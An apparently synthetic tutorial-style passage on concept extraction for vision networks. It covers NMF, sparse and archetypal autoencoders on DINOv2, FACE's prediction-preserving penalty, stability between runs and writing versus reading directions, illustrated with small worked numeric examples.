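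Concepts can also be hard to separate because their vectors overlap, as in Kim and colleagues' example of brown hair and black hair. Moving the activations towards one also moves them partly towards the other, so both can get a high TCAV score even if only one matters. Kim and colleagues suggest finding a vector by training a classifier to distinguish the two concepts from each other instead of from random pictures. This vector shows which of the two the class depends on more, but not how much each contributes.

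Concepts that occur together cause a similar difficulty. If riders appear in nearly every motorbike picture, the pictures contain little information about how the network would respond to one without the other. Sobol masks still vary the two concepts' coefficients independently, so the importance estimates come largely from combinations the network has rarely encountered.

### Sets of concepts that are enough, or that change the prediction

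Scores for single concepts don't show when either of two concepts is enough for the prediction, as with the car's wheels and headlights. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both must be minimal, meaning that a set no longer qualifies if any concept is removed from it.

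Suppose the network predicts "car" when min(1, wheels + headlights) is above 0.5. There are then two abductive explanations, {wheels} and {headlights}, and one contrastive explanation, {wheels, headlights}. If the network needed both concepts to predict "car", {wheels, headlights} would be the only abductive explanation, and {wheels} and {headlights} would be the contrastive ones. The sets therefore distinguish two cases that can look the same in a list of importance scores.

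Canizales and colleagues get their concepts from a list of 150 to 300 words rather than by factorization. They use CLIP's text encoder to turn captions containing each word into a concept vector. A linear map, fitted on training images, translates the studied network's activations into CLIP's activation space, and another translates them back. They erase some concepts in CLIP's space, translate the activations back, and pass them to the network's head to check whether the prediction changes.

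With 200 concepts there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sets, too many to check. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so they can test whether a set is enough to keep the prediction by erasing all other concepts once. They report experimental support for this assumption, but concepts with negative contributions can violate it. Suppose the network predicts a class when its logit is positive, and the contributions are +2 for fur, +1 for ears, −1.5 for grass and −1 for sky. Fur alone gives a logit of 2, so it passes the test. But restoring grass and sky while ears stay erased lowers the logit to −0.5, so fur isn't enough.

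The method was tested on CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19, using photographs of animals and objects and satellite images. For satellite images of lakes that VGG19 classified as pasture, one of the searches found an average of more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image, all equally valid by the definition.

Many of these explanations apply to only a few images, while a few apply to most. With at least one way of erasing concepts, five or fewer explanations covered every image in each of the four groups in the main results. Sets of one or two concepts usually covered more images than larger sets. In some images of ships, {harbour} alone was enough for the prediction. When CLIP itself was the classifier, one of the most common explanations for ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage", which Canizales and colleagues count as an irrelevant concept.

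The results also depend on how the concepts are erased, and no erasure method was consistently the best. One method makes the activations perpendicular to the erased concept vectors while trying to preserve their overlap with the others. Another, SpLiCE, rebuilds the activations from a few concepts and leaves out the erased ones. A third, LEACE, uses labelled images to find a transformation after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. Erasing one concept can also change the strength of others. With VGG19, SpLiCE often changed the prediction even when it erased nothing, because the rebuilt activations were too different from the originals. Canizales and colleagues therefore stopped using it for that network.

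## Would another method or another run find the same concepts?

An importance score depends on how the activations are divided into concepts, and the same activations can often be divided in several ways. Suppose an image has two positions with the activation vectors (2, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 3), where the channels again respond to brown, green and texture. The fur vector (2, 0, 1) and the grass vector (0, 3, 1) reconstruct both exactly, with coefficients of 1 and 1 at the first position and 2 and 1 at the second. The two activation vectors can also serve as the concept vectors. Each position then has a coefficient of 1 for its own vector and 0 for the other, and the squared error is also zero.

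The table adds a third solution and gives each concept's weight under a head with class weights (1, −1, 0). The contributions use coefficients averaged over the two positions.

| Concept vectors | Coefficients at each position | Concept weights | Contributions to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) | (1, 1) and (2, 1) | 2 and −3 | +3 and −3 |
| (2, 0, 1) and (2, 3, 2) | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
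| (2, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 3) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | −1 and 1 | −0.5 and +0.5 |

All three solutions rebuild the same activations, so the logit is 0 in every case. An analyst who got the fur and grass vectors would report strong evidence for the class and equally strong evidence against it. One who got the activation vectors themselves would report two weak effects, from concepts that both mix brown with green. The arbitrary scale of concept vectors doesn't explain this difference, because rescaling a vector doesn't change its contribution.

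For any invertible k × k matrix Q, HW equals (HQ⁻¹)(QW), so QW is an equally accurate set of concept vectors. NMF excludes every Q that would put a negative number in either factor, but several may remain, as the example shows.

### When the factorization is unique

In the example, the concept vectors can't be further apart than fur and grass, because a vector beyond either would need a negative amount of green or brown. They also can't be closer together than the two activation vectors, or they couldn't rebuild both. Every pair between these limits works.

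Positions that show a single concept can make the factorization unique. The earlier four-position image had one position with only fur and another with only grass, so the concept vectors couldn't move any closer together than fur and grass. That image's factorization is unique apart from the order and scale of the concept vectors.

Having positions that contain only one concept is not enough to make the solution unique. When the two activation vectors serve as the concept vectors, each position contains exactly one concept, yet other solutions exist because the concept vectors can still move further apart. They cannot do so if each concept has a channel that no other concept uses, as fur has brown and grass has green.

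The proof assumes that the fit is exact and that no concept vector is a weighted sum of the others. In a channel that only one concept uses, the entries of the new vectors QW are a positive multiple of one column of Q. Those entries can't be negative, so Q can't have negative entries. The same argument applied to pure positions rules out negative entries in Q⁻¹. Q can therefore only reorder and rescale the concepts, because no other kind of matrix lacks negative entries both in itself and in its inverse.

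Real activations rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, and the pure positions are never labeled. CRAFT probably makes pure rows rarer by averaging over whole crops. Even when one best solution exists, the update rule can stop at a worse one.

### Recovering concepts that are known in advance

In some experiments, researchers know which factors generated the images and can check whether a method finds them. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) asked when a method is guaranteed to find them. Their motivating example is a traffic light at night that a ResNet50 classified as a jack-o'-lantern. Most jack-o'-lantern pictures have dark backgrounds, so darkness may explain the error, but an analyst would miss this if the method combined darkness and something else into one concept.

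They assume that a fixed number of components, such as wall colour or object size, generated every image, and that each component has its own direction in activation space. A method identifies the components if its coefficients always match the true ones, apart from order and scale. The table gives the conditions under which they prove that each of four methods identifies the components. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose coefficients are statistically independent. Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) and independent mechanism analysis (IMA) are their own methods.

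| Method | Condition on the components | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | uncorrelated, with unequal variances | their directions are perpendicular |
| ICA | independent, and at most one has a normal distribution | none |
| DMA | none | each component changes different pixels |
| IMA | none | the components' pixel changes are perpendicular, and their relative sizes vary between images |

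PCA couldn't recover the fur and grass vectors, because they share the texture channel and so aren't perpendicular. ICA isn't guaranteed to recover darkness and jack-o'-lanterns, because they tend to occur together and so aren't independent.

DMA allows for such correlations. If wing colour affects only a bird's wing pixels and head colour only its head pixels, DMA can look for concepts whose derivatives cover separate parts of the image. Darkness breaks this condition because it alters pixels everywhere. DMA also needs an encoder that ignores changes no component could cause. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most real images don't strictly meet these requirements.

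IMA's condition on relative sizes prevents another ambiguity. If an image generator had separate components for the left and right halves of the sky, and both always changed their pixels equally strongly, a method could just as well find upper and lower halves instead.

They also tested a classifier trained on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, using a score that reaches 1 when each discovered concept predicts exactly one true component and vice versa. When the components were independent, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37. When floor and background colour were correlated, DMA scored best, but only 0.39 to 0.44. Recovery was far from complete even with a small network and known components.

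The theorems don't cover NMF, and they assume no more components than channels. They are also about the components that generated the images, not the ones the head uses.

### One problem with different constraints

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats most concept extraction as dictionary learning, in which every method minimises ‖A − HW‖² but restricts H and W differently. An analyst who chooses a method therefore also chooses a set of constraints. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary.

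| Method | Constraint on the coefficients H | Constraint on the concept vectors W |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | a single 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | none |
| PCA | none | perpendicular, length 1 |
| NMF | no negative entries | no negative entries |
| Semi-NMF | no negative entries | none |
| SAE | few non-zero entries in each row, computed by a trained encoder | none |

Two methods can return different concepts for the same activations without either having failed. In the four-position image, NMF and PCA both rebuild A exactly, but with different vectors. The choice between methods depends on which constraint seems right for the network. For example, K-means suits a layer where each position holds one pattern, while NMF suits a layer where patterns add up and never cancel.

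### How a sparse autoencoder works

For an activation vector a, the SAE computes

u = TopK(ReLU(aE + b)), â = uW

where E and b are the weights and constants of the encoder. TopK keeps the largest few coefficients, say eight, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies the remaining coefficients by the concept vectors W to get â, its approximation of a. Training adjusts E, b and W together by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between a and â. (This encoder is separate from the encoder of the network under study.)

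The encoder's weights can differ from the concept vectors. For fur and grass, weights of (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 1/3, 0) give the correct coefficients from the brown and green channels alone. Using the concept vectors as weights would also count the texture that fur and grass share. Once trained, the encoder handles a new image in one pass, whereas CRAFT has to solve a least squares problem.

Limiting the number of active concepts allows the dictionary to hold more concepts than the layer has channels. Suppose a layer has two channels, and three concepts have the evenly spaced vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation vector (−1, 1.73) has dot products of about −1, 2 and −1 with them. An encoder that keeps only the largest gives the second concept a coefficient of 2, and the decoder returns (−1, 1.74), which is almost the original vector. This works only if few concepts are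 present at once. If all three were equally strong, their vectors would cancel and leave an activation of zero.

Without a limit on how many concepts can be active at once, a large dictionary can be useless. When NMF has as many concepts as channels, it can make each channel its own concept and rebuild the activations perfectly, without learning anything about which channels work together.

SAEs suit vision transformers partly because their concept vectors can have entries of either sign, so they can represent negative activations. Semi-NMF can too. The bigger difference is that SAEs train on small batches with the usual deep learning tools, while the standard algorithms for NMF and k-means don't. This helps with large datasets, such as the more than 250 million patch vectors that DINOv2 produces from the ImageNet photographs.

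### What SAEs have found in DINOv2

Fel, Lubana and colleagues used the method from *Archetypal SAE* to find concepts in DINOv2 that few analysts would have thought to test. One was active on barbers but not on their clients, another on the shadows of dogs, and a third on the edges of petals.

In a larger study, *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a dictionary of 32,000 concepts to a DINOv2 with 768 channels, allowing eight concepts per token. The approximation captured more than 88% of the variance in the activations. DINOv2 has no class labels, so they used linear heads trained afterwards for classification, outlining objects and estimating depth, and scored each concept by its average contribution to the head's output.

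The three tasks relied on mostly different concepts. The 50 most important concepts for outlining objects all followed edges and contours. The important concepts for depth fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows, and to changes between coarse and fine texture.

For classification, the researchers found concepts they called "Elsewhere" concepts. For rabbits, one of the three most important concepts was active almost everywhere except on the rabbit. When they masked parts of the image, this concept disappeared once the rabbit was hidden. Attention can carry information about the rabbit to the background tokens, so the concept seems to mean roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here". A heat map of its coefficients alone would suggest instead that the head relies on the background.

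A heat map shows where a concept's coefficient is high, but the evidence for the concept may come from somewhere else. This is a serious problem for any method that lays coefficients over the image, including DFF when applied to a transformer. Hundreds of other concepts can't appear on a heat map at all because they are active only on register tokens, extra tokens that correspond to no patch. They respond to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur or lighting.

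The dictionary also fits badly with the usual assumption behind SAEs, that a network stores its concepts as nearly perpendicular directions and uses only a few at a time. Three concepts, which indicated the left, right and bottom of the image, were active throughout the data. Some pairs of concepts pointed in almost opposite directions, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. An SAE needs two concepts for such a pair because its coefficients can't be negative, while PCA could use one factor with positive and negative coefficients.

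Fel, Wang and colleagues propose that a token is instead a sum of several mixtures. A patch on a rabbit might combine a mixture of animal types, a mixture of positions and a mixture of depths. A transformer's attention layer would produce such sums, because its parallel units each output a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds these outputs. Fel, Wang and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. One result is that weighted averages of about ten reference points per image rebuilt that image's tokens more accurately than the SAE did.

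If they are right, the activations of one layer still don't reveal the separate mixtures. For example, adding every point of a horizontal line segment to every point of a vertical one fills a square, but so does adding two squares half as wide in the same way. Fel, Wang and colleagues prove that such decompositions are generally not unique, and suggest using the attention weights and earlier layers to choose between them.

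The method's designers also tested SAEs on SigLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, as CLIP does. In a test described below, the constraint on the dictionary again affected which concepts the SAE recovered.

### Concepts with more than one direction

Asking for less detail also reduces the ambiguity. In the two-position example, all three pairs of concept vectors lie in the same plane, so a method that treated the plane as one concept would get the same answer from each pair. However, it would no longer separate fur from grass.

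*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines a concept as a subspace, which may be a line, a plane or something with more dimensions. To find the subspaces, MCD writes each activation vector as a combination of as few others as possible. These others tend to come from the same subspace as the vector, so MCD clusters vectors that appear in each other's combinations. It then applies PCA within each cluster to find the directions that span the concept's subspace.

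Whatever lies perpendicular to all the concepts goes into one extra term. As long as the subspaces don't overlap, every activation vector a splits in exactly one way into a part for each concept and this remainder:

a = a₁ + … + aₙ + a⊥

With a linear head, the contributions of these parts add up to the logit, apart from the constant, as in ICE. Vielhaben and colleagues call this completeness and argue that it ties the concepts to the model's reasoning. But random subspaces would also satisfy it, provided that the remainder gets its own term, so completeness does not show that the concepts are the right ones. All three rows of the table at the start of this section satisfy completeness.

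They also measure how much of the class weights v lies within the concepts:

η = 1 − ‖v⊥‖² / ‖v‖²

Here v⊥ is the part of v that is perpendicular to every concept. For the class weights (1, −1, 0), η is 0.4 with fur alone and about 0.99 with fur and grass. In their experiments, they added concepts until η reached 0.5, so half of the squared length of the class weights lay outside the concepts.

The MCD paper compared its method with others by removing concepts from pictures of ten ImageNet classes, starting with the most important one, and filling the gaps with plausible content. A ResNet50's accuracy fell faster when MCD's concepts were removed than when those of ACE or a version using k-means were. With PCA, accuracy fell after the first concept was removed and then stayed level, which suggests that PCA had put everything relevant into one concept. The paper acknowledges that a concept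 covering the whole object would produce the sharpest fall but explain very little. The comparison included ICE only with PCA, although ICE's designers got their best user-study results with NMF.

### Measuring agreement between runs

Researchers measure stability by matching each concept vector from one run with a different vector from another run and averaging the cosines of the angles between them. A cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The score uses the matching with the highest average:

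stability = max over matchings π of (1/k) Σᵢ cos(wᵢ, w′π(i))

The best assignment of the fur and grass vectors to the two activation vectors pairs fur with (4, 3, 3) and grass with (2, 3, 2). Both pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.84, so the stability is 0.84. The contributions of the matched concepts differ by a factor of six despite this seemingly high stability.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared several methods on DINOv2, using dictionaries of 2,000 concepts. The table shows how much of the activations' variance each method reproduced and how stable its concepts were. Convex-NMF is a version of NMF that builds its concept vectors from actual activation vectors.

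| Method | Variance reproduced (%) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.93 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5 | 0.93 |
| SAE with a penalty on large coefficients | 83.9 | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3 | 0.93 |

The TopK SAE was among the most accurate but least stable methods. In one comparison, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close match in another run, where the nearest vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

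An average stability of about 0.5 could mean that half of the concepts returned and the other half were new, as Fel, Lubana and colleagues interpret it, or that every concept turned by 60 degrees. An analyst could keep the returning concepts in the first case but couldn't trust any of the concepts in the second. Reporting the cosine for each concept would distinguish the two cases.

### Did the archetypal constraint make the runs agree?

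The archetypal SAE in the last row is Fel, Lubana and colleagues' remedy for this instability. It requires every concept vector to lie in the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of data points with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Using every data point would be too expensive, so the method first reduces the data to 32,000 k-means centres, the rows of a matrix C. The dictionary is then

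W = SC + Λ

where each row of S holds one concept's averaging weights. The relaxed version includes a small correction Λ, which lets a concept vector move a limited distance outside the hull.

The two-position example shows why this could help. The convex hull of (2, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 3) is the line segment between them, and only its two end points can rebuild both positions. The strict constraint leaves just that solution, which every successful run would find. However, it is the solution with mixed concepts, because the hull doesn't contain the fur and grass vectors.

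Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, question whether the constraint caused the agreement in the DINOv2 experiments. They point out that the archetypal runs shared the same k-means centres, and that training starts with each concept vector equal to one of those centres. The dictionaries were therefore identical before training, although the encoders differed. Plain SAEs normally start from random dictionaries, so their dictionaries had to converge during training, while the archetypal ones only had to stay near their shared starting point.

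Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement between runs at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs with different starting points become more similar as they train. Only stabilization indicates that the data determine the concepts.

They tested this with a public notebook from the archetypal SAE's designers, which uses DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits. For each version, they trained two SAEs, matched their concepts, and measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the matched concepts.

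| Version | Distance between runs | Variance reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE, random start | 0.433 | 57.3 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.243 | 54.2 |
| Archetypal SAE without the hull constraint | 0.068 | 57.0 |
| Plain SAE, started from the k-means centres | 0.068 | 57.0 |

Removing the archetypal SAE's constraint made the runs agree more closely. The last two rows are identical because an archetypal SAE without its constraint is a plain SAE that starts from the k-means centres, so they count as a single piece of evidence.

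For these pictures, a shared start was enough to make the runs agree. This doesn't show what the constraint would do if archetypal SAEs started from different dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung tested that only on Pythia-160m, a small language model. The constrained runs moved closer together, from a distance of about 0.88 to 0.35, but plain SAEs reached 0.17 in the same training time. The constraint therefore slowed convergence, and it might do the same in DINOv2.

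They also object to the way cosines are used. If all the activations share a large average, the vectors point in similar directions whatever else they contain. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions after their average, (10, 0), is subtracted. For DINOv2, the average cosine between k-means centres was 0.30 before centring and almost exactly zero afterwards. Fel, Lubana and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which would remove the shared average, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations in their own experiments, so this problem doesn't affect the table above.

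Their evidence on images is narrow. They tested one class, trained for 20 passes through the data, and used the notebook's settings without searching for better ones. They acknowledge that longer training could change the order of the results. The original experiments used all of ImageNet and four runs per method. The stability of 0.93 reported there corresponds to a distance of about 0.07, much less than the 0.243 for rabbits, so the two set-ups clearly differ in ways that affect stability.

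Researchers also disagree about what counts as another run. According to Brzozowski and Chung, two earlier studies changed the starting values and kept the order of the training data fixed, whereas the archetypal experiments changed the order and kept the starting dictionary. The two earlier studies also contradict each other on whether TopK SAEs are more or less stable than SAEs that penalise large coefficients. A stability score therefore means little unless the researchers report what they varied.

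The archetypal SAE also did well on two tests that don't compare runs. One measured how closely the best-matching concept vector aligned with each class's weights. On a ResNet50 with 32,000 concepts, average alignment was 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.31 for a plain TopK SAE. The other checked whether some concept indicated the presence of each object in collages of four. On DINOv2, the strict archetypal SAE was right 95% of the time and the TopK SAE 81%. On SigLIP, the figures were 96% and 83%. The lower scores are less impressive than they look, because if a collage shows four out of 20 possible objects, a detector that always answers "absent" is right 80% of the time.

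Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has benefits other than stability. Their plain SAE matched or beat the archetypal one when both had the same initialization, so the obvious next step is to run the plain SAE with that initialization on these two tests as well.

### Why stable concepts can still be unfaithful

Perfect stability is easy to achieve. A method that declared every channel a concept would return the same dictionary in every run, for any network, and PCA gives the same factors each time as long as their variances differ. In both cases the agreement comes from the rules of the method, so it is not evidence about the head.

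Stabilization is better evidence, because runs from different starting points can agree only if something in the data or the constraints leads them to the same result. But they agree on patterns that reconstruct the activations well. For example, every run would probably find a strong pattern for image brightness, even if the classifier's head ignored it.

Unstable concepts can still be faithful. One run may find a single concept for fur while another finds separate ones for long and short fur, and the head may respond to all three directions. In the table at the start of this section, the contributions in each row are also correct for the concepts in that row. But the analyst can't claim that the network itself divides its evidence into fur and grass, because a different division explains the same logits equally well.

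## Are these the concepts the model uses?

To claim that a ResNet50 mistook an astronaut for a shovel because of the ski pants, an analyst needs an argument with several steps:

1. A few concept vectors rebuild the activations.
2. The head makes the same prediction from the rebuilt activations.
3. Removing one of the concepts changes the prediction.
4. Therefore the model uses that concept, under the name that people give it.

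Each of these statements can be true while the one after it is false.

### A good reconstruction can lose the prediction

Suppose a layer has two channels, and two images have the activation vectors (10, 1) and (10, 0). With k = 1, NMF finds the concept vector (1, 0.05) and rebuilds the images as roughly (10.02, 0.5) and (9.97, 0.5). The reconstruction keeps 99.75% of the squared size of the activations, but the second channel is now about 0.5 for both images.

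If the head uses only the first channel, little has changed. But suppose its logit for "train" is 20 times the second channel's value, minus 10, and the logit for "not train" is 0. The original images have "train" logits of 10 and −10, so the head assigns a probability of more than 99.99% to "train" for the first and to "not train" for the second. The rebuilt images both have "train" logits close to 0, so the head gives "train" a probability of about 50% for each.

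The lost channel varied too little to matter to the squared error, while the head gave it a large weight.

*FACE* reports that this happens in real networks. When CRAFT's reconstructions replaced a ResNet-34's activations for images it had classified correctly, the head's accuracy on the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. For "English springer", CRAFT and ICE preserved the predicted class but changed the probabilities considerably. In ICE's own tests, accuracy fell by only 2–5% with 30 or more concepts, but an average over many classes can hide a large drop in one of them.

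### FACE penalises changed predictions

FACE adds a second term to the objective of NMF:

minimise ½‖A − HW‖² + λ KL(p‖q) subject to H ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Here p is the list of class probabilities that the head computes from the real activations, q is the list it computes from HW, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

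It is zero if the two lists are identical. For the first image in the example, it is about 0.67, even though the reconstruction looked almost perfect.

The penalty can also push the reconstructed activations away from their real values. With k = 1, the concept vector (10, 1) and the coefficients 1 and 0 reconstruct the two images as (10, 1) and (0, 0). Both predictions are now exactly right, but the second image's first channel has changed from 10 to 0, which gives a squared error of 100 out of a total of 201.

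FACE changes H and W in small steps that lower the objective, and sets any negative entry to zero after each step. Lee and Seung's multiplication rule doesn't work here because the new term depends on the head. The encoder and the head stay fixed. Like CRAFT, FACE factorizes the pooled activations of image crops from one class, with k = 25.

The table gives the published results for ResNet-34 on ImageNet, COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). The error is the average squared difference per entry of A, and lower values are better throughout.

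| Method | ImageNet: error | ImageNet: KL | COCO: error | COCO: KL | CelebA: error | CelebA: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.148 | 0.212 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.498 | 0.110 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.375 | 0.021 |

ICE always had the smallest reconstruction error but never the smallest KL divergence, so a lower error evidently doesn't guarantee better predictions. FACE had the smallest KL divergence on all three collections, though it was only slightly lower than CRAFT's on ImageNet. The gap was wider on MobileNetV2, a smaller network, where FACE had a divergence of 0.221 and CRAFT 0.400. FACE also kept 100% accuracy on every ImageNet and COCO class tested with ResNet-34.

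It is less clear that the penalty caused these improvements. In one test on ImageNet, the KL divergence was 0.302 for every λ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, and it rose when λ was larger. A λ of 10⁻²⁵ practically switches the penalty off, yet it gave the same result as 10⁻⁵, the value used in the ImageNet experiments that varied the number of concepts. The starting values of H and W mattered far more in a test on the class "golf", where the KL divergence was 1.49 with random values and 0.09 with values from a standard approximation of A.

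In another test that supports the penalty, replacing it with one on squared differences between logits raised the KL divergence on ImageNet from 0.220 to 0.315. The CelebA result is also better evidence, because the designers used a large λ there and found that stronger penalties improved the explanations. But that classifier had only four classes (three hair colours and wearing a hat), which probably made its predictions easier to match. A fair test on ImageNet would run CRAFT with FACE's starting point and optimiser but without the penalty.

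### How much can a prediction still change?

*FACE* justifies the penalty with Pinsker's inequality, a general result about probabilities:

Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ| ≤ √(2 KL(p‖q))

For a KL divergence of 0.02, the right-hand side is √0.04 = 0.2, so the absolute changes in the class probabilities sum to at most 0.2. Since any probability that some classes lose must go to others, no class can gain or lose more than 0.1.

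That is enough to change a close decision. If the probabilities for two classes go from 55% and 45% to 45% and 55%, the KL divergence is about 0.02 and the absolute changes sum to 0.2, which almost reaches the bound. The bound guarantees that the predicted class stays the same only if it leads every other class by more than 20 percentage points.

FACE's average KL divergence was near 0.02 only on CelebA. On ImageNet it was 0.220, which gives a bound of 0.66 and allows up to a third of the probability to move. These are also averages over many images. If 99 images have a divergence of zero and one has a divergence of 2, the average is 0.02, but the inequality allows any change for that one image.

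### Matching predictions don't pick out one set of concepts

The FACE paper goes further and says that its concepts align better with the "model's true reasoning". For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, while FACE's was the body fur. For the CelebA class "gray hair", CRAFT highlighted hair and FACE highlighted facial features, and the paper concludes from this that the network relies on the face.

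The penalty can't support this conclusion alone. Three different pairs of concept vectors exactly rebuild the earlier activation vectors (2, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 3). Because the rebuilt activations match the real ones, any head makes the same predictions from both, and the KL divergence is zero for all three pairs. Nothing in FACE would then favor fur and grass over the two mixed patterns, so its result would depend on where the search started.

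The guarantee also covers only the rebuilt activations. It doesn't cover how the prediction changes when an analyst removes a concept, because removal produces new activations on which the penalty was never computed. *FACE* argues that a small KL divergence makes the class probabilities respond almost linearly to the concept coefficients. An exact reconstruction is a counterexample, since its KL divergence is zero but the head is as non-linear as before.

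FACE's higher scores on deletion and insertion curves are more relevant, because those tests do remove concepts. They show that the concepts FACE ranks as important have large effects, but not that the network divides its evidence the same way. The FACE paper acknowledges the lack of a user study, so it's also unknown whether the penalty makes the concepts harder to recognise.

### Removing a concept when the network has a spare

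*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false discoveries in the study of neural networks, gives a small example in which different explanations match a network's outputs equally well. The network receives 0 or 1 as input. Two internal units each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1.

If an analyst fixes the second unit at zero, the output is still correct for every input, so an explanation that mentions only the first unit passes the test. Explanations that mention only the second unit or both units also pass. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two explanations with one unit are equally simple.

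The analyst can instead set the first unit to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but an explanation that mentions only the second unit predicts 0. The same test on the second unit rules out the explanation that mentions only the first, so only the explanation that mentions both remains.

The same problem affects concept explanations, as the head that recognises cars by wheels or headlights shows. Removing either concept alone has no effect, but adding wheels to the activations of an image that has neither would raise the score. Adding concepts as well as removing them is therefore worthwhile, although both can produce activations that no image would. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

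Setting a concept's coefficient to zero removes everything its concept vector contains, so an analyst who sees the prediction change still has to know what was removed. If the vector is (2, 3, 2), a mixture of fur and grass, the change is the effect of removing both and can't be attributed to fur alone.

### The direction that writes a concept and the one that reads it

A network can store a concept along one direction and detect it with another. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) call these the encoding and decoding directions in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. The encoding direction describes how an activation vector changes when more of the concept is present. The decoding direction is a set of weights that recovers the amount of the concept from the activation vector.

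In the fur and grass example, one more unit of fur adds (2, 0, 1) to the activations, so this is the direction that writes fur. The weights (0.5, 0, 0) read the amount of fur, because they give 1 for (2, 0, 1) and 0 for the grass vector (0, 3, 1). The weight on texture is 0 because a unit of either fur or grass adds the same amount of texture.

Confusing the two directions can lead an analyst to misjudge a concept's importance. Suppose a class has weights (0, 0, 1), so its logit depends only on texture. One more unit of fur raises this logit by 1, because fur has texture. But moving the activations along the reading direction until the reading rises by 1 adds (2, 0, 0), which leaves the logit unchanged. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that fur has no effect on this class.

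A CAV from a linear classifier is a reading direction, one that detects a concept in the activations, because training chooses the weights that best separate the two sets of pictures. TCAV uses it as if it were a writing direction, one that adds the concept to the activations. In NMF, the rows of W are writing directions, and the least squares calculation of the coefficients reads the concepts.

### Estimating the writing direction

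If z is the reading at each position, an estimate of the writing direction is

w = cov(a, z) / var(z)

The covariance measures how each channel of the activation vector a varies with z, and dividing by the variance scales the result to one unit of the concept. *ConEx* computes each concept vector by averaging the activations of segments that show the concept and subtracting the average for segments that show other concepts. The formula gives this same difference when z can only be yes or no, so the *ConEx* vectors are also estimates of writing directions.

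The formula gives the wrong result when concepts occur together or exclude each other. The four positions used earlier have activation vectors (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2), (0, 3, 1) and (2, 3, 2), with fur coefficients of 1, 2, 0 and 1. From these, the formula gives (2, −1.5, 0.5) for fur instead of (2, 0, 1). Fur appears to reduce green only because positions with more fur have less grass.

Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore use only positions where the concept is present, and assume that the other concepts vary independently of it there. With the two positions that show only fur, the formula gives exactly (2, 0, 1). If we add the position that shows both fur and grass, the assumption fails because fur is weaker where there is grass, and the formula gives (2, −1.5, 0.5) again.

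The method learns each concept's reading and writing directions together, without labels. It looks for reading directions that assign each position to only a few concepts, and it makes each one as close to perpendicular as possible to the other concepts' writing directions.

The method also uses the head. It moves the activations to a point where every concept detector is at its decision threshold, and favours directions for which the head's class probabilities at that point are as even as possible. Its hypothesis is that a network's prediction should be uncertain when the evidence for every concept is ambiguous. Like FACE, it links the concepts to the head during the search, but it does so through this hypothesis rather than a reconstruction.

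To check the pairs on real networks, they started from images that contained a concept and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the concept's reading. They then compared the resulting change in activations with the estimated writing direction. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, the cosine between the two was above 0.7 for about 90% of the concepts. That is far above chance in a space with hundreds of channels, but a cosine of 0.7 still means an angle of about 45 degrees.

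### Concepts that are easier to name had less influence

Doumanoglou and colleagues compared their pairs with PCA and NMF on a ResNet18 that recognises 365 types of places. They labelled each direction automatically with the best-matching concept in Broden. A detector's precision is the share of the positions it marks that carry its label. Influence, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a class's probability rises or falls when the activations move along the writing direction, averaged over all concepts and classes.

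The table gives the results for 448 directions. One version of the method moves the activations to the undecided point freely, and the other moves them only along the writing directions.

| Method | Precision | Positions with at least one concept | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.25 | 75% | 0.73 |
| NMF | 0.67 | 51% | 0.69 |
| Paired directions, free movement | 0.83 | 86% | 0.59 |
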